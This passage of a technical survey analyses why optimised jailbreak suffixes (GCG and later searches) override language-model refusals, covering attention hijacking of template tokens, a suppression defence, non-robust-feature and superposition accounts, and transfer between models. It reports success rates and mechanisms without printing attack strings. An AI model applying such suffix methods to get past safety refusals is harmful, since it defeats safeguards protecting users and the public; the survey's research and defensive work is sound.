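With $n=100$, the weight is 0.01 if $s=0$, 0.60 if $s=5$ and 0.995 if $s=10$. The weights add up to one, so the other 100 tokens together have a weight of 0.40 at $s=5$ and 0.005 at $s=10$.

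A long prompt gives little protection. The added token takes half the weight when its score is $s=\ln n$, which is 4.6 for 100 tokens and 11.5 for 100,000. If several tokens are added, each can have a lower score. Twenty tokens added to a 100-token prompt, each with a score of 3, would together take 80% of the weight.

The effect in this example is large because the text contains a new token with a high score, not because any function involved is steep. The weight of the added token never changes by more than 0.25 per unit of score, and Luo proves that the function that turns scores into weights has a Lipschitz constant of only 1/2.

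A smoother kind of attention wouldn't prevent this. Kim and colleagues designed a version that scores two vectors by how close they are, and proved that it has a finite constant for vectors of any length. A perfect match scores zero and everything else scores below zero. If the added token matches perfectly and the other 100 tokens score $-10$, the added token again gets 0.995 of the weight.

The smoothness theory explains small changes to embeddings better than it explains added tokens. If $\|A\|R^2$ is 100, moving a vector by a tenth of its length can change a score by as much as 10 in the most sensitive direction, enough to raise a token's weight from 0.01 to 0.995. Steep attention scores could explain why the small embedding changes in Xhonneux and colleagues' training are effective.

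### Treating a text as a distribution

*A Mathematical Theory of Attention* compares texts of different lengths by treating each one as a distribution that puts a share of $1/n$ on each of its $n$ vectors. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is roughly the smallest average distance the shares must move to turn one into the other. Adding one token to 100 changes less than 1% of the distribution, and adding 20 changes a sixth of it. Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes (2021), in *On the Regularity of Attention*, proved that attention has a finite Lipschitz constant with respect to this distance when the vectors have limited length.

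This puts suffixes and small movements on one scale, but the constant is huge. Castin and colleagues give the upper bound

$$\|V\|\,(1+3\|A\|R^2)\,e^{2\|A\|R^2},$$

which doesn't depend on $n$. If $\|A\|R^2$ is 100, the exponential alone is about $10^{87}$.

The example of one token among many explains the exponential. Every score lies between $-\|A\|R^2$ and $\|A\|R^2$, so an added token can outscore the others by up to $2\|A\|R^2$. In a very long text, the new token is a tiny part of the distribution, but its weight can be nearly $e^s$ times its share. Castin and colleagues proved that exponential growth is unavoidable. In their worst case, all the vectors but one are clustered together. They add that real texts are far too short to reach this extreme, so the $\sqrt n$ bound is more relevant in practice. If the length of the vectors is not limited, there is no finite Lipschitz constant.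 *On the Lipschitz Continuity of Set Aggregation Functions and Neural Networks for Sets* (2025) proves this for the earth mover's distance, a form of Wasserstein distance, even when attention scores vectors by closeness.

### What causal masking changes

Masked attention depends on word order, which a plain distribution ignores. Castin and colleagues therefore gave each vector a position between 0 and 1, and allowed shares to move only between vectors at the same position. The distance between two texts with different sets of positions is infinite. A prompt with a suffix has more positions than the same prompt without one, so the two are infinitely far apart and the bound does not limit the suffix's effect.

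The bounds are more useful for comparing additions of the same length. If the model is smooth, similar additions lead to similar outputs, which limits how many clearly different outputs an attacker can reach. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) studies prompts made of vectors placed before a model's input. It proves that the amount of output such a prompt can control grows at most linearly with the prompt's length, which agrees with Fort's measurements, and it also proves a limit that holds for prompts of any length.

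The linear bound depends on the Lipschitz constant only through its logarithm, so even a constant of $10^{264}$ gives a usable limit. An attacker can control at most about 175 output vectors per added vector, if each output must be correct to within a hundredth of the maximum vector length. This limit doesn't explain why a short suffix gives an attacker so much control.

Masking also limits where a suffix can act. The request comes before the suffix, so the model computes the same vectors for the request with or without the suffix. The suffix can affect only the positions after it, which are the template tokens that open the model's turn, and then the reply.

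### What universal suffixes do to the template tokens

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, traced this route in Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. They used GCG to make 1,200 suffixes, each for a single harmful request, and tested them on 741 requests. They measured success using a classifier trained to grade jailbreaks. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

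They took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to the template tokens in every layer. Nearly all the attacks then failed, whereas blocking attention from the suffix to other parts of the text stopped only some of them. When they wrote an affirmative opening into the reply themselves, blocking the same route still stopped more than 60% of attacks for most suffixes, so the suffix does more than produce that opening.

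They also tested the route in the other direction, using 300 pairs of attacks, each with one failed and one successful attack on the same request. They copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful attack into the failed one. In most cases this made the failed attack work, even though the prompt still contained the failed suffix.

To measure how much the suffix contributes, they split the attention output $Y$ at the last template token into a sum of contributions $y_i$, one from each token. The dominance of a group of tokens $T$ is

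$$D_T=\frac{\big\langle \sum_{i\in T}y_i,\;Y\big\rangle}{\|Y\|^2},$$

which measures how much of the output comes from that group. The dominance of all the tokens together is 1. On 30 harmful requests, GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of other suffixes, including random text, formatting instructions and a handwritten jailbreak. In some layers the suffix supplied nearly all of the output, and the request supplied almost none. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking.

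Suffixes that were more universal tended to have higher dominance. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation was 0.55 in layer 20, where it was strongest. The correlation persisted among attempts that the model refused, so high dominance isn't just a by-product of success. When the researchers made the search favour stronger hijacking, the share of requests on which the average suffix worked rose from 11% to 21% in Gemma 2, and from 35% to 39% in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

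The researchers then tried to suppress the hijacking. They reduced the 1% of contributions from the user's tokens to the template tokens that had the highest attention weights to a tenth of their size. The table shows the results on about 1,500 GCG prompts, chosen so that about 60% worked before this change. AlpacaEval measures how well a model follows ordinary instructions, and MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test.

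| Model | Attack success | With suppression | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 60.0% | 9.3% | 65.6% → 63.4% | 56.7% → 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | 60.0% | 16.3% | 35.2% → 34.2% | 57.5% → 56.9% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 60.0% | 23.7% | 54.3% → 52.7% | 67.3% → 66.7% |

The defence greatly reduces attack success with little downside. But these suffixes came from attacks on the unprotected models, and an attacker who adapted to the defence might do better, for example by looking for suffixes whose effect is spread over more tokens.

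### A steep function or ordinary attention

Attention is designed to let a few tokens outweigh many. If a user ends a long request with "answer in French", those words should change the whole reply, so a suffix's strong influence is not in itself a defect. GCG suffixes seem to be an extreme use of this normal mechanism. They dominate more than ordinary instructions do, and the models lose little ability when the strongest contributions are reduced.

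There is also some evidence of steepness. One of Chen and colleagues' attacks on a filtered model mostly failed once the software split the attack's suffix into different tokens, so a slight change to a string can have a large effect.

A universal suffix instead makes the model less sensitive to the request. If the suffix takes 99.5% of the attention weight at a template token, the request contributes only 0.5% of the average, and changing the request barely changes the output there. This would explain why a single suffix can work on many requests, since the same few template tokens precede every reply. The reply can still answer the specific request, probably because later positions attend directly to the request's unchanged vectors.

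The hijacking account is incomplete. A rank correlation of 0.55 accounts for only about 30% of the variation in universality, and some failed suffixes also had high dominance. Dominance measures the size of a suffix's contribution but not its content, such as whether it weakens the refusal direction. Ben-Tov and colleagues studied only GCG suffixes in detail and left other kinds of attack to future work. It is also unclear why the model gives so much weight to strings that are meaningless to people.

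## Are adversarial suffixes non-robust features?

The theory of non-robust features may explain why a model gives so much weight to a gibberish suffix. If the theory holds for text as well as images, the suffix contains patterns that people can't see but that help a model predict ordinary writing.

### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled so that it averages zero over the data and has a variance of one. With two classes, the label $y$ is 1 or −1. A feature is *useful* if its sign tends to match the label:

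$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho\quad\text{for some }\rho>0 .$$

It is *robustly useful* if this still holds after an attacker has made the most damaging change in the perturbation set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma\quad\text{for some }\gamma>0 .$$

A *non-robust feature* correlates with the correct label on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can remove or reverse that correlation with a small change to the input. Suppose we measure the correlation between a feature $f(x)$ and the label $y = \pm 1$ by the average of $y\,f(x)$, which is 0.8 for one feature and 0.2 for another, and the attacker can lower either by 0.3. The first feature still helps at 0.5, but the second falls to −0.1 and on average points to the wrong class, so it is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using both.

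### The mislabelled images

Ilyas and colleagues made two versions of their mislabelled training set, in which a slight alteration pushes each image towards its wrong label. They chose the wrong labels at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, such as labelling every dog a cat and every cat a truck. If a new network trained on the second version learned from the visible shapes, it would call every dog a cat and so do worse than guessing on ordinary images.

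| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, labels changed by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The table shows accuracy on ordinary test images. Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10.

In a published response, Gabriel Goh found that the alterations also shift visible features slightly, and that a network can get a small part of its accuracy from this leakage. The fixed rule largely answers this criticism, because under it the visible features lead to the wrong class. Preetum Nakkiran raised a more serious criticism by constructing adversarial examples from which a new network can't learn a good classifier. Non-robust features are therefore one cause of adversarial examples, but the experiment can't show how many they account for.

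A later criticism matters more for language models. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) report that non-robust features are useful when a network learns from labels but much less useful under self-supervised training, where it learns from unlabelled images, for example by filling in hidden parts. They conclude that these features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next token, which is closer to filling in hidden parts than to learning labels. Li and colleagues also found that self-supervised networks trained on robust features alone were still easy to attack, so non-robust features cannot be the only source of their weakness.

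### What the claim would mean for text

For a language model, the closest thing to a label is the text that comes next. So if adversarial suffixes are non-robust features, some feature must predict compliant replies in ordinary text, and the suffix must increase that feature.

The formal definition of a non-robust feature is less helpful for text than for images. Under the usual pixel limit, features that people can see, such as the shape of a dog, mostly survive an attack, so the non-robust features are the invisible ones. But if the attacker may add any 20 tokens, almost every feature of a text is non-robust. For example, "the user wants an answer in French" is a visible feature that predicts a French reply, and a few added words can switch it on. Calling a suffix a non-robust feature is therefore interesting only if the suffix raises a predictive feature that people can't see in it.

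### Harmless features that override refusals

In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether a feature drawn from harmless data could override a model's refusal. They took 1,000 harmless prompts and had a model answer them in a single style, either as poems or as structured, point-by-point answers. For each style, they searched for one suffix that would make a model reply that way to any prompt. They then added the suffix to 520 harmful requests, which they had not used in the search.

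The table gives results for suffixes made of freely chosen vectors. The style columns show how often replies to new harmless prompts had the intended style, and the other columns show how often the model answered a harmful request, as judged by GPT-4.

| Model | Poem style | Harmful requests answered | Structured style | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 94.2% | 3.8% | 98.4% | 99.4% |
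| Llama 3 (8B) | 83.8% | 5.4% | 94.6% | 93.6% |
| Mistral (7B) | 92.8% | 89.0% | 98.6% | 98.1% |
| Vicuna (7B) | 94.6% | 91.8% | 97.8% | 98.4% |

With real tokens instead of vectors, the structured suffix worked on 67.8% of harmful requests to Llama 2 and the poem suffix on none.

Mistral and Vicuna have weaker safety training, and almost any strong influence on style seems to be enough to break their refusals. The Llama models are more informative because only the structured suffix overrode their refusals, even though both suffixes controlled the style of harmless replies and both came from examples of a model complying. This is probably because structured answers are common when a model is being helpful and rare when it declines, so the format predicts compliance. Zhao and colleagues similarly suggest that many harmful requests involve step-by-step instructions, but they didn't measure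 how often the format and compliance occur together in the models' training data.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result without any suffix. After training on 1,000 harmless replies in the structured format, Llama 2 answered 80.4% of harmful requests, compared with 20.2% after training on randomly chosen harmless replies and 14.2% after training on poems.

Zhao and colleagues also made suffixes from harmful examples and added them to harmless prompts. Some of these suffixes gave the replies a recognisable style. One produced bullet points for 78.4% of harmless prompts and broke 77.8% of refusals in Llama 2. Another, made of vectors, led to storytelling in only 23.8% of replies to harmless prompts but broke 93.5% of refusals, so the style can't be the main reason this suffix works.

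Other suffixes had no visible style, and Zhao and colleagues don't say what share did. They allow that such a suffix may have a feature people fail to recognise, or none, so it is hard to refute the theory by finding suffixes with no visible style. The features they did find are visible to people, unlike the faint patterns in images. Their results show that suffixes can work by strengthening ordinary predictive features, but not that gibberish suffixes contain hidden features.

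Sparse autoencoders provide some evidence about hidden features. These small networks rewrite a model's activations as a short list of active features from a large learned dictionary. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared the lists for adversarial suffixes made on different models. It measured overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either, and the average was 0.36 between suffixes and 0.09 between suffixes and random text. If each list had 50 features, two suffixes would share about 26 of them, and a suffix and a random text about 8. So these suffixes resemble one another inside the model, which may help them transfer, but the overlap doesn't show whether the shared features predict anything in ordinary text.

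### Refusal as a late addition

One objection to the analogy is that language models learn to refuse differently from how image classifiers learn a label like "dog". An image classifier learns its classes from the start of training, using tens of thousands of labelled pictures, so it can pick up faint patterns that go with each class. A language model learns to refuse after it has learned to write, and from comparatively few examples. There may be no general pattern in ordinary text that separates requests to refuse from requests to answer. In that case a suffix has no well-generalising feature to exploit, and it may simply disrupt a behaviour that was only lightly trained.

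However, the feature could predict compliance instead of refusal. Training text contains a huge number of examples of compliance, such as questions followed by answers and instructions followed by steps. Features that signal that an answer will follow generalise very well, and a suffix that strengthens them would compete with a refusal that the model learned later. This fits the results with structured replies.

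Safety training also creates labels, and a model can learn any pattern that predicts them. Xhonneux and colleagues' models, for example, learned to refuse commands and answer polite questions. The phrasing was useful in training, where harmful requests were commands, but a slight rewording makes it predict the wrong label. This fits the definition of a non-robust feature almost exactly, so safety training can produce such features. However, polite questions are very different from gibberish suffixes, and nobody has shown that optimised suffixes exploit the same kind of shortcut.

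### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition explains gibberish differently. On this account, a suffix can work even if nothing in it has ever predicted compliance.

Suppose a model stores three features in two dimensions. It can represent them as unit vectors $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ at 120 degrees to one another, so the dot product of any two is −0.5. To read how strongly a feature is present in the activation $h$, the model takes the dot product of $h$ with that feature's vector and treats negative results as zero.

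Suppose the first feature is "decline this request", the second is "text about sailing" and the third is "text in capitals". If only the first is active, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become 1, 0 and 0. The model reads all three features correctly whenever only one is active.

Now an attacker adds text that activates sailing and capitals at strength 0.6 each. The arrows for these two features add up to exactly the opposite of the first arrow, so

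$$h=v_1+0.6\,(v_2+v_3)=0.4\,v_1 .$$

The reading for "decline this request" drops from 1 to 0.4, so a model that declines only when the reading is above 0.5 now complies. The readings for sailing and capitals are both −0.2, so neither registers, although together they caused the drop.

With more features, the reading of feature $j$ is

$$v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j),$$

where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. The sum is the interference. Suppose 50 unrelated features are active at strength 0.2, and each overlaps with feature $j$ by 0.1 in one direction or the other. In ordinary text the directions are mixed, and the interference is typically about 0.14. An attacker who picks 50 features that all push the same way gets 1.0. The resulting text would look like a jumble, because the features have nothing in common except their overlap with the target.

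The result with mislabelled images doesn't distinguish between the two theories. Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition predicts the same result, because the alterations are interfering combinations of features that are useful in themselves, and a new network can learn from them.

### Tests on toy networks and image classifiers

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) tested the idea on small networks that compress many rarely active features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. As the networks began to represent more features than they had dimensions, which is called superposition, their vulnerability to small worst-case input changes more than tripled. This vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

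Gorton and Lewis repeated this in 2025 and found a correlation of about 0.99 between features per dimension and vulnerability to the same type of attack. The relationship was less regular with a more standard attack. Vulnerability dipped when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition. The arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number. In a real image network, a strong attack raised the number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as the theory predicts, but a weaker one-step attack raised it only to 128.

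The theory also predicts that adversarial training should reduce superposition, since a network can only become robust by giving up overlapping features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that this isn't always so. They used a sparse autoencoder to measure each feature's share $p_i$ of a layer's total activation, and calculated

$$\psi=\frac{e^{H(p)}}{N},\qquad H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i ,$$

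where $N$ is the number of neurons. If 200 features had equal shares in a layer of 100 neurons, $\psi$ would be 2. Adversarial training cut the number of effective features by up to 60% in image classifiers with ten classes, but with two classes it could double the number while the networks became more robust. Small networks tended to lose features and large ones to gain them.

This rules out the simple theory that more superposition always means more vulnerability. The theory could still hold if vulnerability depends on how features are arranged, because a network with spare room could add features that don't interfere with the ones that decide the class. Bereska and colleagues also measured superposition in the language model Pythia-70M, but they didn't attack it.

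The most detailed test is by Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They trained networks to pick the largest of several class totals after squeezing the input through a narrow layer. If $w_s$ and $w_t$ are the directions in which the network reads the source class and the target class, and $W_e$ is the matrix that compresses the input, the best small attack is proportional to

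$$W_e^\top(w_t-w_s).$$

Attacks found by gradient search matched this formula closely, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the network is linear and its gradient points in this direction anyway. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also cautions that the formula alone does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability. Better evidence is that when the narrow layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the features no longer overlapped, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

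Stevinson and colleagues then put a narrow layer before the last step of image classifiers and checked whether overlaps between classes predicted the side effects of an attack, such as whether turning a truck into a car also raised the score for "ship". On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten, one for each class. But two dimensions also cut ordinary accuracy from 89.3% to 58.7%. With ten dimensions, attacks still succeeded, but the overlaps explained little about them. So they claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary. Their main experiments also cover only the final layer.

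### Tests on language models

None of these studies attacked a language model. The closest test is in *Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues, 2025), which used sparse autoencoders to find pairs of features in Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small that had unrelated meanings but overlapping directions. Pushing the activations along one feature moved the next-token probabilities towards words associated with the other, and the shift grew with the overlap.

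They also tested this with text, placing snippets that activate an overlapping feature before a prompt and counting how often words of the target type appeared among the model's 30 most likely next tokens. For place names in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the rate was 28.2% with snippets for strongly overlapping features, 24.5% with random snippets and 37.2% with snippets for the place-name features themselves. Several other differences between overlapping and random snippets were about as small, and in some cases the random snippets had the higher rate. For science words in Pythia-70M, for example, the rate was 23.1% with overlapping snippets and 28.6% with random ones.

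The features may not be entirely unrelated either. When Gong and colleagues asked a language model which of two pairs was more closely related, it chose the overlapping pair 64.3% of the time, although they had matched the pairs for surface similarity. Part of the effect could therefore come from real associations between the features. The study's snippets were also ordinary text that happened to activate a feature, so the small effects are weak evidence of what an optimised suffix could achieve. The researchers didn't test refusals.

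### An experiment that would decide

Researchers could adapt the experiment with mislabelled images to text fairly directly. They could take a harmless task with known answers, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and give each review a random label. For each review, they would find a gibberish suffix that makes one model choose that label, then train a second model on the reviews with their suffixes and random labels. If the second model judged ordinary reviews with accuracy well above chance, the suffixes must contain patterns that predict sentiment in ordinary text. The researchers would have to exclude suffixes containing readable hints, because such hints would be the text version of Goh's leakage. They could then repeat the experiment with answering and refusing as the labels.

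Training a second network on the alterations would not distinguish the two theories, because both can explain why it might learn from them, and its failure to learn would count against both. To distinguish them, researchers would have to change how much the features overlap while keeping the training data the same. Stevinson and colleagues did this on a small scale by forcing one class direction to stay at right angles to the others. Attacks between the other classes then did not affect that class's inputs.

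The equivalent experiment in a language model would be to train two copies on the same data, but in one of them keep the refusal direction orthogonal to other known features. The refusal direction is the direction in the activations whose strength correlates with refusing. Researchers would then search for new suffixes against each copy. If suffixes were much harder to find for the altered copy, interference would be a cause of the vulnerability. If they were as easy to find for both, and the random-label experiment had succeeded, predictive features would be the better explanation.

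The comparison would mean little unless both copies refused plain harmful requests equally often. The harder problem is that sparse autoencoders recover only some of a model's features, so an attacker might still find overlaps that the researchers missed. A small model trained from scratch on artificial text with known features would avoid this problem, but it would be less like a real chatbot.

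## Why do suffixes found on one model work on another?

If a suffix works by strengthening patterns from ordinary text, models trained on similar text should share the weakness, and the suffix should work on many of them. If it works through accidental overlaps between features in one set of weights, it should usually fail on other models, unless they happen to arrange their features in the same way. Transfer between models could therefore help decide between these theories, but researchers disagree about how much suffixes transfer.

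### How often suffixes transfer

In 2023 Zou and colleagues used GCG, their search method, to optimise suffixes on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco, and reported that these suffixes also worked on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and others. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the search on the same combinations of source models and tested the suffixes on 13 open models. They measured how much a suffix raised the success rate above that of the plain request, so requests that a model would have answered anyway didn't count as transfer.

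Some suffixes worked on Guanaco-7B and MPT-7B-Chat, but the average increase in attack success was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4.

The type of safety training made a large difference. Six of the 13 models had gone through preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse replies, and almost no suffixes transferred to them. The others had learned to refuse, if at all, only by imitating example replies, and suffixes transferred to them more often. A model trained by imitation can refuse plain harmful requests just as reliably and still be easier to break with a suffix. Meade and colleagues trained a Llama 2 base model on replies from Llama2-7B-Chat, and the copy gave harmful replies to only 0.2% of plain harmful requests. GCG broke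 the copy within a few steps, while the original was much harder to break.

GCG was often too weak to test transfer from the preference-optimised models. Three suffixes optimised directly on Llama2-13B-Chat raised the attack success rate on that model by an average of only 4 percentage points. They also failed on Llama2-7B-Chat, which isn't surprising because they barely worked on the model they were optimised on. Meade and colleagues limited each search to 24 hours and claim only that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable suffixes for these models, not that none exist.

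*TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used a later search designed to find suffixes that transfer between models. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests on which suffixes from three source models succeeded against seven others.

| Target model | Suffixes from Qwen-2.5-7B | Suffixes from Llama-3-8B | Suffixes from Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 6% | 10% | 10% |
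| Gemma-7B | 6% | 10% | 4% |
| Qwen2-14B | 3% | 16% | 2% |
| Yi-1.5-9B-Chat | 25% | 47% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5% | 14% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 4% | 11% | 3% |

Suffixes do transfer in these results, but mostly at low rates, and success depends heavily on the target model. The rates include any requests that a model would have answered without a suffix, which may explain some of the high rates for Yi. The commercial models in the table are also several generations old.

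### The refusal direction

To see what a transferable suffix does inside a model, researchers look at the refusal direction. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, compute it from a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones. They run the model on each prompt, record the activation vector at the last token in layer $\ell$, and subtract the average for the harmless prompts from the average for the harmful ones:

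$$v^{\ell}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}a^{i,\ell}_{\text{harm}}-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}a^{j,\ell}_{\text{harmless}} .$$

Each layer gives a different vector, and the researchers keep the one that most affects the model's behaviour. The method comes from Arditi and colleagues, who found in 2024 that adding this vector to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests and removing it suppresses refusals of harmful ones.

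Ball and colleagues then define three quantities for a request and a suffix. *Refusal connectivity* is the dot product of $v$ with the request's activation without the suffix. *Suffix push* is how much the suffix lowers that dot product. *Orthogonal shift* is how far the suffix moves the activation at right angles to $v$.

Suppose each activation has two numbers, and harmful prompts average (3, 1) while harmless ones average (1, 1). The refusal direction is the difference, (2, 0). A request with activation (2.8, 1.5) has a refusal connectivity of 5.6, which is its dot product with that direction. If a suffix moves the activation to (1.5, 2.5), the dot product falls to 3.0, so the suffix push is 2.6. The orthogonal shift is 1, the change in the second number.

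### What predicts success on a new request

Ball and colleagues used GCG to make 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four models. They tested every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 results per model. They then fitted a statistical model that predicts success from the three quantities. The table shows how much the log-odds of success change when each quantity rises by one standard deviation. The last row is the share of variation that the three quantities and their interactions explain.

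| | Qwen 2.5 (3B) | Vicuna (13B) | Llama 2 (7B) | Llama 3.2 (1B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Variation explained | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |

Suffix push is the strongest predictor of success for every model except Vicuna, where how strongly the request itself activates the refusal direction matters more. For an average suffix and request on Qwen, the fitted chance of success is about 3%, and increasing push by one standard deviation raises it to about 39%. On Llama 3.2, the same increase raises the chance from 0.14% to only 0.41%. Orthogonal shift raises the fitted chance on all four models when it is the only predictor, but its effect shrinks or changes sign once push is added.

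The subject of the request hardly matters. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained at most 4.8% of the variation, and almost none on Vicuna.

These correlations concern new requests to the same model, and they don't show why a suffix would push two different models in the same way. Push is also hard to separate from success, because a model that isn't refusing will probably have less activation along its refusal direction. Changing the push is a better test of whether it causes success. When Ball and colleagues altered the GCG search on Llama 3.2 to favour more push, the success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting and fell below 1.4% at two others. When they reworded requests to activate the refusal direction less, suffixes succeeded more often, but the correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. Push seems to be a cause, but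 these experiments changed success rates much less than the correlations would suggest.

### Strong and weak models

Ball and colleagues also tested transfer between Llama 3.2 and Qwen. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2, which was harder to break, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama 3.2. Suffix push again had a strong effect on transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, but there were too few successes in the other direction to analyse.

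This is only one pair of models, but Du and colleagues' results fit the same pattern. Of their three source models, Llama-3-8B was the hardest to break with ordinary GCG (it succeeded on 7% of requests, compared with 28% for Qwen and 71% for Vicuna), and its suffixes transferred best. They succeeded on an average of 18% of requests across the seven targets, while suffixes from the other two averaged 10%.

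One explanation is that breaking a well-defended model takes a stronger suffix, which then also works on weaker models. But developing a suffix on a model that is hard to break isn't enough to make it transfer, since Meade and colleagues found that suffixes from preference-optimised models didn't transfer reliably.

A suffix can also fit its source too closely. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports that suffixes with a loss of 1.5 or more, which count as failed searches, worked on other requests 71.3% of the time, more often than suffixes with a lower loss. It suggests that a longer search adapts the suffix to details of one request. Ball and colleagues also found suffixes that failed on the request they were optimized for but worked on others. Both results are about transfer between requests, but the same overfitting could plausibly reduce transfer between models.

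### Shared representations

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) propose in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that a jailbreak transfers when two models represent text similarly. They tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters. Each model answered each of 10,329 jailbreak prompts ten times, and a judge scored every reply from 0 to 1. The *strength* of a prompt is its average score on the source model. They counted a prompt as successful on the target model if its best reply scored at least 0.5.

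The study compared two models' representations by running both on 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, it listed the 100 other prompts with the closest activations in each model. It measured agreement between the two lists as the number of prompts on both divided by the number on at least one. Random lists would score about 0.005.

A jailbreak's strength on the source model predicted its success on the target better when the two models were more similar. All highly similar pairs shared jailbreaks, as did some dissimilar pairs. The link between similarity and transfer was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters. These scores measure whether the same prompts rank highly on both models, so a pair could score well even if the target rarely complies.

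The jailbreaks came from a fixed set of 33 strategies, including role-play and translation into less common languages. A strategy that people devised without a particular model in mind may work on most models, but that is different from a suffix optimised on one model transferring to others.

Angell and colleagues ran a second experiment that addressed both the cause of transfer and the question of suffixes. They took three pairs of models from different families and used distillation, training one model in each pair, the student, on the replies of the other, the teacher, to 52,000 harmless instructions. They also trained the student on its own refusals so that it wouldn't forget how to refuse, and never used the teacher's replies to harmful requests.

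In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning the two models' lists of 100 neighbours shared about 59 prompts on average instead of 44. After distillation, jailbreaks that were strong on the student worked better on the teacher. In all three pairs, GCG suffixes made on the distilled student also transferred better than those made on the student before distillation.

This distillation result is stronger evidence than the correlations because the target stayed the same and only the source changed. But distillation does more than raise the similarity score. The student also learns how the teacher words its answers, so a suffix optimised to produce those words may work better on the teacher. Similarity levelled off early in training, and transfer didn't follow the same curve. Angell and colleagues think this is because they measured similarity at a single layer. A control student trained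 on a third model's replies would help separate the effect of similarity from the effect of wording.

### Copies of one model

If shared representations cause transfer, suffixes should transfer especially well between a model and its fine-tuned copies, which start from the same weights, but the evidence for this seems mixed.

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, fine-tuned eight released chat models on five ordinary tasks each, including mathematics and coding. GCG prompts made on a released model worked better on its fine-tuned copies than prompts made on unrelated models did. Prompts made on the released model had an average success rate of 9% to 40% on the copies, compared with 30% to 70% for attacks made directly on the copies. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals, but this wouldn't explain why prompts from the released model worked best, because weaker refusals would make a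 copy easier to attack with prompts from any model.

They also trained a simple classifier on the parent's activations to predict which prompts would transfer to a copy it hadn't seen. For Llama 2, it was right about 75% of the time from the middle layers on. A classifier that always predicted failure might do as well, since only about 24% of prompts transferred from this model in a separate test. But the trained classifier's accuracy rose in deeper layers, which suggests it had learned something.

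Du and colleagues, by contrast, report that suffixes found on three chat models failed on every request when tried on fine-tuned copies of the same models. They conclude that suffixes hardly transfer between a base model and its adapted version.

But the fine-tuning in this experiment was a defence against suffixes. It taught each model to respond in a special way to 100 rare "trap" tokens, so that an attacker's search would drift towards those tokens and get stuck on harmless replies. The experiment shows that training a model to resist suffixes can stop old ones from working, but it gives little evidence about whether they work on copies fine-tuned for coding or customer service.

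Du and colleagues' method of counting successes also makes the defence look stronger. They count a harmful reply as a failed attack if the suffix contains at least one trap token, which they treat as enough to trace it. In another test, the same attack got 91 harmful replies from the defended models, and all of them counted as failures. Suffixes made on the original models had no particular reason to contain trap tokens, so their success rate of zero may still be mostly genuine. The result from ordinary fine-tuning is the better guide to how copies inherit a weakness.

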